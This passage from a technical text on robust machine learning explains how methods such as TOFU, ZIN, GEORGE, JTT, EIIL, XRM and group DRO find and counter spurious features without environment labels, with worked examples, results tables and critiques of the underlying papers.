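- **T.1.** For each label $y$, divide the target examples with that label into clusters according to their values of $f_Z$.
- **T.2.** Train the final classifier to minimise the worst-case risk over all clusters of all labels.

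Bao and colleagues use k-means for T.1. This algorithm assigns each example to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both operations until the assignments stop changing. They set $k$ to 2 in their main experiments. If $C_{y,k}$ is cluster $k$ of label $y$, the final objective is

$$\min_f \; \max_{y,\,k} \; R(f; C_{y,k})$$

Nobody has to name the unstable feature or record its value, and the source classifiers never make predictions on the target data. Suppose, in the two-feature example, that $f_Z$ has learned to output $x_2$ and the target data resemble $E_2$. The clusters are then the four combinations of $y$ and $x_2$, so minimising the worst-case risk selects $x_1$, as it did when we grouped the examples by whether $x_2$ equals the label.

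### Why both comparisons stay within one label

When $f_1$ splits $E_2$, $x_2$ equals the label in every correct prediction and differs from it in every mistake. Among examples with label 1, $x_2$ averages 1 in the correct set and 0 in the mistakes, so it separates the two sets completely. If we pool both labels, $x_2$ averages 0.5 in both sets. A representation that outputs $x_2$ would then have a loss of 0.3, no better than one that outputs a constant.

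After pooling, the correct predictions and the mistakes differ only in how often $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, which is 80% of the time in the correct predictions and 20% in the mistakes. The squared difference of 0.36 exceeds the margin, so a representation of this agreement has zero loss. But $x_1$ is the source task's stable feature and may be irrelevant to the target task.

Bao and colleagues confirmed that pooling is harmful by running S.3 without fixing the label. On the transfer from ODD to EVEN, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 19.2%. Average accuracy over the six beer-review transfers fell from 77.0% to 64.0%, which was still above the 55.8% for fine-tuning.

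Clustering in T.1 must also be done within each label, but for a different reason. If we clustered all the $E_2$-like target data together by $x_2$, 90% of each cluster would have the label that $x_2$ indicates. Predicting the label from $x_2$ would give an error rate of 0.1 in both clusters, compared with 0.2 for predicting it from $x_1$, so worst-case training would select $x_2$, the unstable feature. Clustering within each label puts the examples whose label differs from the one $x_2$ indicates into separate clusters.

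### What the theorem establishes

Theorem 1 of the TOFU paper concerns the true unstable feature $Z$. It keeps the assumptions behind PI's theorem, including that the covariance between $Z$ and the label is higher in $E_i$ than in $E_j$, and adds two more:

- all values of $Z$ are equally common within each set of correct or wrong predictions;
- the covariance is positive in both environments.

For batches from $E_j$ that share a label, the theorem then gives

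$$\|\bar Z(X_1^\checkmark) - \bar Z(X_2^\checkmark)\| < \|\bar Z(X_1^\checkmark) - \bar Z(X_3^\times)\|$$

almost surely if the batches are large enough. The proof uses the law of large numbers. As the batches grow, the two averages over correct predictions approach the same value, while the average over mistakes approaches a different one. The left side therefore shrinks to zero and the right side does not.

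The difference between those averages comes from Corollary 1, whose printed inequalities appear to be reversed. The corollary states that, for label 1, the average of $Z$ is higher among mistakes than among correct predictions, but its proof derives the opposite. The two-feature example agrees with the proof, since for label 1, $x_2$ averages 1 among correct predictions and 0 among mistakes. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the printed version, but its conclusion is unaffected because it only needs the averages to differ.

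A more serious weakness is that the theorem covers only the classifier from the environment with the stronger correlation. The algorithm also runs the other classifier in the opposite direction, which in the two-feature example means running $f_2$ on $E_1$. If $f_2$ always gives its most likely label, it makes no mistakes there, so there are no batches to compare. If it samples its predictions, as the proofs assume, $x_2$ equals the label in every example of both sets, while $x_1$ equals it in 85% of the correct predictions and 26% of the mistakes, as we saw for PI. Within one label, only the stable feature $x_1$ distinguishes the correct predictions from the mistakes, so this direction would train $f_Z$ to represent the feature that TOFU should leave out.

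Less extreme correlations give a mixed result. For example, $x_2$ might match the label in 90% of examples in one environment and 80% in the other, while $x_1$ matches it in 80% of examples in both. In the direction that the theorem covers, the match rate would then differ between correct predictions and mistakes by 63 percentage points for $x_2$ and 27 for $x_1$. In the opposite direction, it would differ by 26 points for $x_2$ and 46 for $x_1$.

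With these numbers, $x_1$ also satisfies the theorem's inequality, so the inequality is not unique to the unstable feature. The theorem shows that a representation of $Z$ would separate the batches, but not that training finds this representation. As with PI, the source classifiers probably need to rely mainly on the unstable feature, and experiments have to test whether they do on real data.

### Twelve transfers with a known unstable feature

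Bao and colleagues ran twelve transfers between pairs of tasks, in both directions. Two use the digits, and six use the look, aroma and palate of beer.

Two more transfers use ASK2ME, where the unstable feature is whether an abstract concerns breast cancer. One task is the question about cancer risk described earlier, and the other asks whether the abstract is informative about how common gene mutation carriers are in the general population. The last two transfers use Waterbirds, where the unstable feature is the background. One task separates 9 species of waterfowl from 9 species of landbirds, and the other separates 36 species of seabirds from 36 species of landbirds. In the test data for both ASK2ME and Waterbirds, the unstable feature is uncorrelated with the label.

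Some of the bird labels are dubious. The list of 36 seabirds includes the western meadowlark, the western wood pewee and the eastern towhee, all of which live on land. Even a classifier that ignored the background would have trouble learning a consistent rule from these labels.

ERM averaged 55.2% accuracy over the twelve transfers, and the best of the 15 baselines averaged 56.4%. TOFU averaged 79.3%, and the oracle model, which knows the unstable feature in the target data, averaged 79.6%. Three of the baselines need only the target data. GEORGE and EIIL form groups from it, while LfF reweights individual examples using the losses of a deliberately biased network.

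Part of TOFU's advantage may come from how Bao and colleagues selected the models. They clustered the validation data with $f_Z$ and chose the TOFU classifier with the best accuracy on its worst cluster, but chose the ERM, reuse, fine-tuning and joint training classifiers by average accuracy. They suggest this explains why TOFU scored about 75% on aroma without any aroma environments to compare, while training with two aroma environments gave only about 68%. A difference that size would account for less than a third of the gap between TOFU and ERM.

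For the digits and reviews, the researchers also checked whether the clusters matched the true unstable feature. Homogeneity is 1 if each cluster contains only one value of the feature, and completeness is 1 if all examples with the same value are in one cluster. The accuracies are percentages:

| Transfer | Fine-tuning accuracy | TOFU accuracy | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
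| ODD to EVEN | 11.2 | 69.1 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| EVEN to ODD | 11.5 | 66.8 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Look to aroma | 53.7 | 75.9 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Look to palate | 49.3 | 73.8 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Aroma to look | 65.2 | 80.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aroma to palate | 47.9 | 73.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Palate to look | 64.3 | 81.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Palate to aroma | 54.5 | 76.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The low homogeneity for digits comes mostly from using two clusters per label for five colours. The best split puts the matching colour in one cluster and the other four in the second. If the matching colour appears on 90% of the images with a given label, this split has a homogeneity of about 0.70 within the label, so TOFU's scores of 0.67 and 0.68 are close to the maximum. If it appears on only 80%, the maximum is 0.64. The paper is inconsistent about the order of the two rates, but TOFU's scores are above 0.64, which suggests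 that 90% is correct for the target data.

The baselines' results varied much more between data sets than TOFU's did. Reusing a representation worked worse on text than other transfer methods, probably because the words that describe a beer's look differ from those that describe its taste. Images share low-level patterns such as edges, so reuse helps more with images. Bao and colleagues trained the digit networks from scratch but used pretrained representations for everything else, and they suspect this is why the baselines did especially badly on digits.

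On ASK2ME, increasing the number of clusters from two to five per label reduced the variation between runs but hardly changed the accuracy. Bao and colleagues expected this because breast cancer is the main source of bias there, and they think more clusters would help where the bias is more complicated.

### Combining several source tasks

A single source task may reveal only part of the bias in the target. Bao and colleagues studied this with three small digit tasks, each with two colours:

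| Source task | Colours correlated with the label |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | red and blue |
| 2 or 3 | red and green |
| 4 or 5 | blue and green |

The target task was to distinguish the digits 6, 7 and 8, and its labels correlated with all three colours. The source tasks were combined by training one $f_Z$ on all their triplet losses together.

With one source task, TOFU's accuracy was between 49.8% and 57.8%, compared with 26.8% for ERM. Adding a second brought no clear improvement, and all three pairs scored about 53%. With all three tasks, TOFU reached 72.3%, close to the oracle model's 72.7%.

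Their explanation is that $f_Z$ learns to separate red from blue and red from green on the first two tasks, but learns to separate blue from green only when the third is added. This suggests that the source tasks need to contrast the particular colours that occur in the target task, not just involve colour in general.

The other kinds of transfer remained unreliable even with all three sources. Fine-tuning averaged 40.3% with a standard deviation of 26.3 points over five runs, and joint training scored 26.4%, about the same as ERM.

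### Transferring from eyeglasses to blond hair

CelebA is a harder test because nobody added a known feature to both tasks. The source task was to predict whether a person wears eyeglasses, with younger and older people as the two environments. The target task was to predict blond hair, and its training and validation data contained only older people. For each of the 38 remaining attributes, Bao and colleagues measured the worst accuracy among the groups formed by combining it with hair colour.

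TOFU's average over these attributes was 84.86%, compared with 61.01% for ERM and 66.80% for the best baseline. That baseline fine-tuned a source representation whose mean and covariance were similar in the two environments. Some of the largest and smallest differences were on these attributes:

| Attribute | ERM | Best baseline on average | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.86 | 34.48 | 66.67 |
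| Lipstick | 51.32 | 56.06 | 76.32 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.53 |
| Receding hairline | 41.18 | 63.64 | 70.00 |
| Eyeglasses | 60.00 | 58.33 | 73.33 |
| Chubby | 57.14 | 28.57 | 57.14 |

TOFU scored higher than this baseline on all 38 attributes, with a median lead of 12.6 points. Leaving out the five o'clock shadow attribute reduces the average lead from 18.1 to 16.1 points, so unlike PI's lead over group DRO on CelebA, this result does not depend on one attribute.

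TOFU did at least as well as all 15 baselines on every attribute except "chubby" and "eyeglasses". The eyeglasses result may be due to eyeglasses being the source task's label. S.3 compares only examples with the same source label, which does little to make $f_Z$ represent eyeglasses. But the best baseline scored only 76.47% on this attribute, and the difference could be chance.

The 38 scores are not independent. TOFU's score is exactly 91.53% for seven attributes, including baldness, moustaches and hats, presumably because so few blond people in the test data have these attributes that the worst group is nearly always the same set of blond people. The samples may also differ between methods, because some of the scores for eyeglasses look like 13 out of 17, 11 out of 16 and 7 out of 13, which could not all come from one small group of photographs.

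Neither problem seems large enough to explain TOFU's lead, and the choice of training settings doesn't seem to explain it either. Bao and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and TOFU's average worst-group accuracy ranged from 70.92%, which is still above the best baseline, to 84.86%.

The clusters were not very pure. Among people without blond hair, the share with arched eyebrows differed by 12 percentage points between TOFU's two clusters, and the share annotators had marked as attractive differed by 13 points. For EIIL, which searches for environments within the target data, the differences were 0 and 2 points. Clusters apparently do not have to isolate an attribute for worst-case training to be useful.

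### When the transfer cannot work

Bao and colleagues say that TOFU does not apply if the source and target tasks share no biases. It would still produce clusters, but they would separate the target data by something irrelevant to its bias. Because the target task has no environments, there may be no sign that this has happened.

The tasks in their experiments also come from the same domain, such as two questions about the same kind of photograph. The same unstable feature can look different in another domain, for example when two hospitals' scanners print markers in different styles. For future work, Bao and colleagues propose training $f_Z$ against a second network that predicts the domain from the representation, which would force the representations of the two domains to look alike.

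Label noise and other shifts between environments can also cause mistakes in S.2, and the theorem does not model them. The noisy digits are weak evidence that TOFU can tolerate them, because the digits' colours follow the recorded labels. But Bao and colleagues also point to their results on CelebA, where the environments differ in age.

TOFU also needs target data that contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, all the "cow" examples have the same background, and k-means divides them by something else. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) create the missing exceptions in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They label patches in a few hundred images, train a secondary network on those labels and use it to swap backgrounds throughout the training set. They report that this works even when no original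 image breaks the correlation, but it requires knowing in advance that the spurious feature is in the background.

Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022) published the code and data for *Tofu*, so other researchers can check the method on all five data sets. The example scripts run one transfer for each data set, including the one from eyeglasses to blond hair.

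## Forming groups when the data has no environments

Without environments or a related task, all we have is a single collection of inputs and labels. In the pooled two-feature data, $x_2$ equals the label in 95% of examples and $x_1$ in 80%, but $E_1$ and $E_2$ are not the only environments that could have produced this pool. Suppose $x_2$ equals the label 95% of the time everywhere, while $x_1$ equals it 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Pooling equal amounts from these two environments gives exactly the same data:

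| Which features equal the label | Share of the pool in both cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.76 |
| Only $x_1$ | 0.04 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

The stable feature is $x_1$ in the original version and $x_2$ in the new one, and we can't tell which version we have from pooled data, however much we collect. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that for any such pool, another process generates the same data but has different stable features, including at least one that was spurious under the original process.

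They also tested this on two versions of Colored MNIST that have the same correlations once pooled. Shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. In one version shape is stable, and in the other colour is. The unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the test data. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Environments given | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
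|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM, which had the environments, did well on both. A method without environments has to assume something about what spurious features are like, and it fails when the assumption is wrong.

### Extra information that is enough

Many data sets record something besides the input and label, such as the time or place of collection. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, uses this extra information, $Z$, to form environments. A function $\rho$ assigns examples to environments using only $Z$. For each environment, ZIN trains a separate classifier on a shared representation and measures how much lower its loss is than that of a common classifier. This difference is a penalty. ZIN trains $\rho$ to maximise the penalty and the representation to keep both the penalty and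 the ordinary loss small.

Two conditions determine whether this works. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach from $X$. For the stable features $X_v$ and each spurious feature $X_s^k$, the conditions are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

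No split based on $Z$ may make the stable features look unstable, and every spurious feature must look unstable in at least one split. Lin and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the stable features.

In the two-feature example, suppose $Z$ is the date and all the data in $E_1$ came before the data in $E_2$. Splitting by date lowers the entropy of the label given $x_2$ from 0.286 to 0.235 bits and leaves the entropy given $x_1$ at 0.722 bits, so both conditions hold.

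If $\rho$ could also use the features and the label, it could split the data by whether $x_1$ equals the label. The label's entropy given $x_1$ would then fall from 0.722 bits to zero, a larger drop than any split could produce for $x_2$. A search over such splits can therefore make the stable feature look like the most unstable one.

As with any split, $Z$ should be neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label. Lin and colleagues trained land-cover classifiers on satellite images of locations outside Africa and tested them on locations in Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy, ZIN with climate data 62.5% and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. They explain that climate data did less well than latitude and longitude because climate itself helps to predict land cover.

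More information also helped ZIN. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature, its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one extra attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6%, and IRM, which had environments based on gender, scored 75.0%.

### Clustering what ERM has learned

One possible assumption is that the spurious feature dominates the representation of an ERM classifier, so that clustering the representation reveals it. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE, which has three steps:

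1. Train a classifier by ERM and record the output of its second-to-last layer for every example.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions and cluster these outputs separately within each label.
3. Train a new classifier by group DRO on the clusters, and keep the version with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

GEORGE chooses the number of clusters automatically. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters, where the classifier tends to do badly. They therefore divide the data more finely and discard clusters that are not well separated.

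They also give a reason to expect separate clusters. If two subgroups with the same label had identical distributions in the representation, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A large difference in accuracy therefore means the subgroups are at least partly separable.

However, a clustering algorithm may find a different division. Suppose we use k-means to divide the examples with label 1 in the pooled two-feature data into two clusters. If the representation contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the same scale, splitting by $x_1$ reduces the variance by 0.16, while splitting by $x_2$ reduces it by only 0.05 because $x_2$ rarely differs from the label. K-means therefore splits by $x_1$, and group DRO selects $x_2$, which is 95% accurate in every cluster.

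If ERM scales the features by their log-odds weights of 1.39 and 2.94, the figures become 0.31 for $x_1$ and 0.41 for $x_2$, and the clusters follow $x_2$ as we want. The switch happens when $x_2$ is about 1.8 times as large as $x_1$ in the representation, so it is not enough for the representation to contain the spurious feature.

On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, and on CelebA from 40.3% to 53.7%. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA, and the clusters explain much of the gap. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men.

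When Sohoni and colleagues clustered CelebA with embeddings from a large pretrained image network instead, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other data sets, the same embeddings did worse than ERM's representation. GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between the two representations.

Clusters can also help identify cases where a classifier does poorly. In a collection of skin lesion images, 48% of the benign examples contained a coloured patch. In 70% of runs, GEORGE separated out a group of benign lesions without patches, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. GEORGE had no labels for this distinction, and the ERM classifier did worse on these cases. However, training on the clusters did not improve the results for this data set.

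Two more recent methods measure how close each example is to the average of its class. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, put an example in the minority group if its representation is closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. In their model the stable feature equals the label, and the spurious feature has size $B$ and agrees with the label with probability $\rho$. The rule finds the minority exactly when

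$$(2\rho - 1)^2 B^4 > 1$$

$B$ only has to exceed 1.05 when $\rho = 0.95$, but 2.24 when $\rho = 0.6$. In the two-feature example, with values coded as $-1$ and $1$, the rule isolates the examples where $x_2$ is wrong even if both features have the same scale. With equal scales, k-means would split by $x_1$ instead.

Li and colleagues then average the means of the majority and minority in each class, rescale the representation to bring examples close to this average, and retrain the final classifier. They report that this improves worst-group accuracy by an average of 20% over ERM.

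*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each example a margin, which is its similarity to its own class average minus its similarity to the nearest other class average. It splits the data at the median margin and applies an invariance penalty across the two halves, which serve as environments. The margins come from the network being trained rather than a separate one, so the environments fit the representation that the penalty acts on.

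If the margin depended only on $x_2$ in our example, $x_2$ would be right in 90% of the low half and 100% of the high half, matching its rates in $E_2$ and $E_1$. But if the margin also depends on $x_1$, every example where $x_1$ is wrong also falls in the low half. $x_1$ is then right in only 60% of that half, so it looks less stable than $x_2$. This problem is smaller when the stable feature has little noise.

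Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. That access includes annotated validation data, which they use to retrain the final layer and choose the model.

### Collecting the mistakes of a biased classifier

Another approach assumes that a network learns the spurious feature first. *Learning from Failure* (2020) describes LfF, which trains two networks together. The first uses a loss that strengthens its early predictions, which makes it more biased. The second gives more weight to examples on which the biased network does relatively poorly.

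*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a simpler procedure, JTT. It trains a regularised ERM model, then trains again with more weight on the training examples the first model got wrong. It has no step designed to make the first model more biased.

As we saw with PI, we learn nothing from mistakes on data from the same environment if the classifier samples its predictions. JTT can work only because classifiers output their most likely label, which in our example always follows $x_2$.

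Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how pure such a set of mistakes is. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the data, and the classifier departs from this feature with probability $\epsilon$, then

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

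The ERM classifier for the pooled two-feature data always follows $x_2$ ($\epsilon = 0$), so all its mistakes are minority examples. With $\rho = 0.95$, the share of mistakes that are minority examples falls to 72% at $\epsilon = 0.02$ and 50% at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The method therefore works best with a classifier that follows the spurious feature almost perfectly.

A large network follows the spurious feature only for a time. It later memorises the exceptions and makes no training mistakes, so it is important to choose when to stop training. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) report that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79% with the best stopping point for the first model and 68% without early stopping.

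Wrong labels also end up among the mistakes, as they did with PI. If annotators record the wrong label in a share $\eta$ of the pooled two-feature data, the share of recording errors among the mistakes of a classifier that follows $x_2$ is

$$\frac{0.95\,\eta}{0.95\,\eta + 0.05\,(1-\eta)}$$

When the noise rate $\eta$ is 0.05, the same as the share of real exceptions to $x_2$, half of the mistakes are recording errors. $x_1$ then matches the recorded label in only 50% of the mistakes, so the mistakes no longer help the next classifier learn $x_1$. With 10% noise, 68% of the mistakes are recording errors, and $x_1$ matches the recorded label in only 39% of them all. Giving these examples more weight would teach the classifier to avoid $x_1$, the stable feature.

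Garg and colleagues use a network's mistakes to build a classification tree, starting with one node for each label. Correct predictions go to an "easy" branch and mistakes to a "hard" one, and the network then learns to predict these branches as well as the label. The tree remains part of the final model, so each prediction also indicates whether the input resembles the easy or the hard examples. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. These figures measure how much of the minority the tree found, but not how many majority examples were in the same branches.

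*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids the stopping problem by testing a fully trained network. Kumar blurs each training image and marks it if the predicted label changes, since he expects blurring to change predictions more easily on memorised examples. On Waterbirds, this marked 70.4% of the minority images, and 36.6% of all marked images belonged to the minority. Using the marks to balance the data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

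This is one run on one data set, and memorisation may not be the explanation. Blurring removes the bird's details but leaves the colours of the background, so it could change the prediction for a waterbird on land even if the network had recognised the bird properly. If the spurious feature were a fine texture, blurring might mark the wrong images.

### Searching for the most revealing split

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) searches for the split that most violates invariance. The method, EIIL, first trains a reference classifier, usually by ERM. It then gives every example a probability of belonging to each environment and adjusts these probabilities to make an invariance penalty as large as possible. Finally, it applies an invariant learning method to the environments it has found.

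IRM's penalty squares a derivative, and in the two-feature example each data point adds a term to that derivative, which is negative if the reference classifier is right and positive if it is wrong. If every environment's risk is a weighted sum over the whole data set, the penalty is largest when all the positive terms are in one environment and all the negative terms are in the other. EIIL therefore separates correct predictions from mistakes, so its groups, like JTT's, depend on which feature the classifier follows.

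An experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this. In one setting, their artificial data closely matched the two-feature example, with the stable feature right 80% of the time and the unstable one 99.9% and 90%. EIIL's mean test accuracy was 70.1%, against 52.9% for ERM. In another setting, the stable feature was right 90% of the time and the unstable one 99.9% and 70%, which made the stable feature the better predictor overall. EIIL's accuracy fell to 38.4%, while ERM's rose to 75.4%.

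Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, search for a different kind of split, one across which a classifier fails to generalise. They use two networks, a Splitter and a Predictor:

1. The Splitter divides the data into a training part and a test part, at random in the first round.
2. A new Predictor learns from the training part by ERM and makes predictions on the test part.
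3. The Splitter learns to keep the Predictor's mistakes in the test part and move its correct predictions to the training part.
4. The process repeats until the gap in accuracy between the two parts stops growing.

The Splitter could make the Predictor fail in useless ways, such as by giving it very few examples or only one label. Bao and Barzilay therefore penalise the Splitter if the training part is far from 75% of the data or if the labels have different proportions in the two parts.

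They tested this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are spurious because they are common in contradictions. Accuracy on the test part was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with the learned one. In the learned training part, most pairs with negation words were contradictions, while in the test part most were not.

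The hardest split is not always the one we want. In the pooled two-feature data, suppose the test part contains the 20% of examples where $x_1$ is wrong and another 5% where both features are right. A Predictor trained on the rest would follow $x_1$ and score 20% on the test part. If the test part instead contains the 5% where $x_2$ is wrong and another 20% where it is right, the Predictor would follow $x_2$ and score 80%. The harder split therefore makes the stable feature, $x_1$, look unreliable. The search might still find the useful split, because the first Predictor follows $x_2$ and its mistakes guide the Splitter.

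Mislabelled examples create the same difficulty. Bao and Barzilay gave 10% or 20% of MNIST images a random wrong label, and in both cases the method put more than 99% of these images in the test part. They suggest using the method to detect label noise, but warn that training for the worst split on such data would force a model to memorise the wrong labels. They also note that the method cannot find a spurious feature if the data has no exceptions to it.

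### Letting two networks relabel each other's data

XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues, looks for mistakes on examples that a network has not trained on, and makes the network more biased as training goes on:

1. Divide the training data into random halves and train one of two identical networks on each.
2. At each step, let each network predict the labels of the half it does not train on. If a prediction is wrong but confident, replace the label with it at random, more often when the confidence is higher.
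3. After training, put an example in the second environment if either network gets its original label wrong.
4. Combine the environments with the labels to form groups for group DRO.

With two labels, the label a network predicts with probability $p$ replaces the current one with probability $2p - 1$. When only $x_1$ is right in our example, a network trained on the pool gives the wrong label a probability of 82.6%, so it replaces the label about 65% of the time. After the replacements, $x_2$ agrees with more of the labels, so the networks follow it more closely. In the end the labels match $x_2$ everywhere, and the changed labels identify exactly the 5% of examples where $x_2$ was wrong. If some labels were already wrong at the start, XRM would collect those examples too, for the reason we saw with JTT.

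XRM does not need to stop early, because neither network can memorise the half of the data it has not seen. It also does not need group labels to choose its settings, because Pezeshki and colleagues pick the settings that change the most class labels. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels was a good predictor of worst-group accuracy after the final training.

Across seven data sets, group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human-annotated groups. Colored MNIST accounts for the whole difference, because XRM's groups gave 69.7% there and the human-annotated groups gave 10.1%. On the other six data sets, the averages are nearly equal, at 79.5% with XRM's groups and 80.1% with human-annotated groups.

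Pezeshki and colleagues also show when XRM fails. Their four versions of Colored MNIST vary which feature is stable and which has the stronger correlation with the label in the pooled data. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Stable feature | Stronger feature in the pool | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37 | 71 |
| Shape | Shape | 67 | 82 |
| Colour | Shape | 75 | 40 |
| Colour | Colour | 85 | 57 |

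XRM does better than ERM whenever shape is the stable feature, even if shape also has the stronger correlation. XRM therefore seems to assume that the easier-to-learn feature is spurious. The data cannot confirm this, since the two versions with the same stronger feature look identical once pooled.

### Results by the annotation each method uses

Many of these methods train without group labels but use them in the validation data to choose settings, which makes comparisons misleading. The following table separates results that use validation group labels from those that don't. It gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Pezeshki and colleagues compiled most of the results, but the GEORGE results are from Sohoni and colleagues, and the row for predicted groups is from Bao and Barzilay.

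| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 |
| LfF | validation | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 |
| EIIL | validation | 78.7 | 77.8 | 70.0 |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO, predicted groups | validation | 88.2 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| ERM | none | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 |
| LfF | none | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
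| EIIL | none | 64.5 | 41.7 | 64.7 |
| JTT | none | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2 | 53.7 | – |
| Learning to Split | none | 86.1 | 83.3 | 72.1 |
| XRM | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

Without annotated validation data, JTT's average over the three data sets falls from 80.1% to 61.5%, slightly below ERM's 62.9%. LfF and EIIL also fall below ERM. So most of their apparent advantage came from the annotations, although the exact size is uncertain. For LfF on Waterbirds without annotations, Bao and Barzilay give 44.1% instead of 75.0%.

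The row for predicted groups shows a simple baseline that Bao and Barzilay say earlier work overlooked. They trained a classifier on the annotated validation data to recognise the spurious feature, used it to label the training data and ran group DRO on the resulting groups. This beat LfF, EIIL and JTT on all three data sets. It scored 77.7% on MNLI, the same as they list for group DRO with true groups, which is higher than the 73.4% in the table.

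Validation data can help even without group labels. GEORGE's score on Waterbirds rose from 76.2% to 83.3% when Sohoni and colleagues stopped reweighting the validation set to match the training proportions, which left more minority examples in it.

Learning to Split and XRM do not depend on annotations in this way, and XRM is much faster. Pezeshki and colleagues report that one run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes with XRM and 20 hours with Learning to Split on the same kind of processor.

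### Which assumption to accept

The choice should depend on what we know about the data beyond its inputs and labels:

- If the data includes a date, place or device that neither causes the label nor results from it, use that first. ZIN can search it for environments, and if it already divides the data into a few parts, PI may work.
- If we suspect a particular feature, annotating a sample is probably the best use of effort. On Waterbirds, 1,199 annotated images were enough to recognise the background with 94.8% accuracy.
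- If we cannot name the feature but know that the intended one is harder to learn than the likely shortcuts, XRM has the best results among the methods in the table that use no group labels. The data must contain exceptions to the shortcut, and wrong labels should be much rarer than those exceptions. Looking through some of the examples it singles out would show which of the two it has found.
- If we expect distinct subtypes within a label, as in medical images, cluster the representation and inspect the clusters before training on them.
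- If the intended feature is itself the easy one, such as the colour of a digit, ERM is safer than any method that treats easy features as spurious.

The two versions of Colored MNIST show that more data from the same pool cannot tell us whether the intended feature is the easy one. If we don't know this, even a small amount of data from a second environment could be more useful than a better grouping algorithm.

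## Training for the worst group or cluster

PI, TOFU, GEORGE and XRM form their groups in different ways, but they all finish with group DRO, which trains a classifier to minimise worst-case risk across those groups. The classifier's stability depends on both the groups and the training procedure.

### The group DRO algorithm

It is hard to minimise the worst-case risk directly, because the worst group can change after every step. PI simply updates the classifier on whichever batch has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was unstable in some settings. Theirs gives each group a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually:

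1. Choose a group $g$ at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on this example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, by a step proportional to the group's weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$$

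In a simplified version, we can update both of two groups at once. Suppose their losses are 0.2 and 1.4, their weights are equal and the step size is 0.5:

$$0.5\,e^{0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.553 \qquad\qquad 0.5\,e^{0.5 \times 1.4} \approx 1.007$$

Dividing by the sum, 1.560, gives weights of 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses did not change, a second update would give 0.23 and 0.77. Normally the classifier improves on the second group between updates, so the weights shift more slowly, and they stop shifting when the two losses are equal.

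We again group the examples in the pooled two-feature data by whether $x_2$ equals the label. The ERM classifier has an average cross-entropy of 0.05 on the majority and 2.27 on the minority, so training for the worst group shifts weight to the minority. The two losses become equal, at 0.50, when the classifier ignores $x_2$ and the minority, which is only 5% of the data, has half of the weight.

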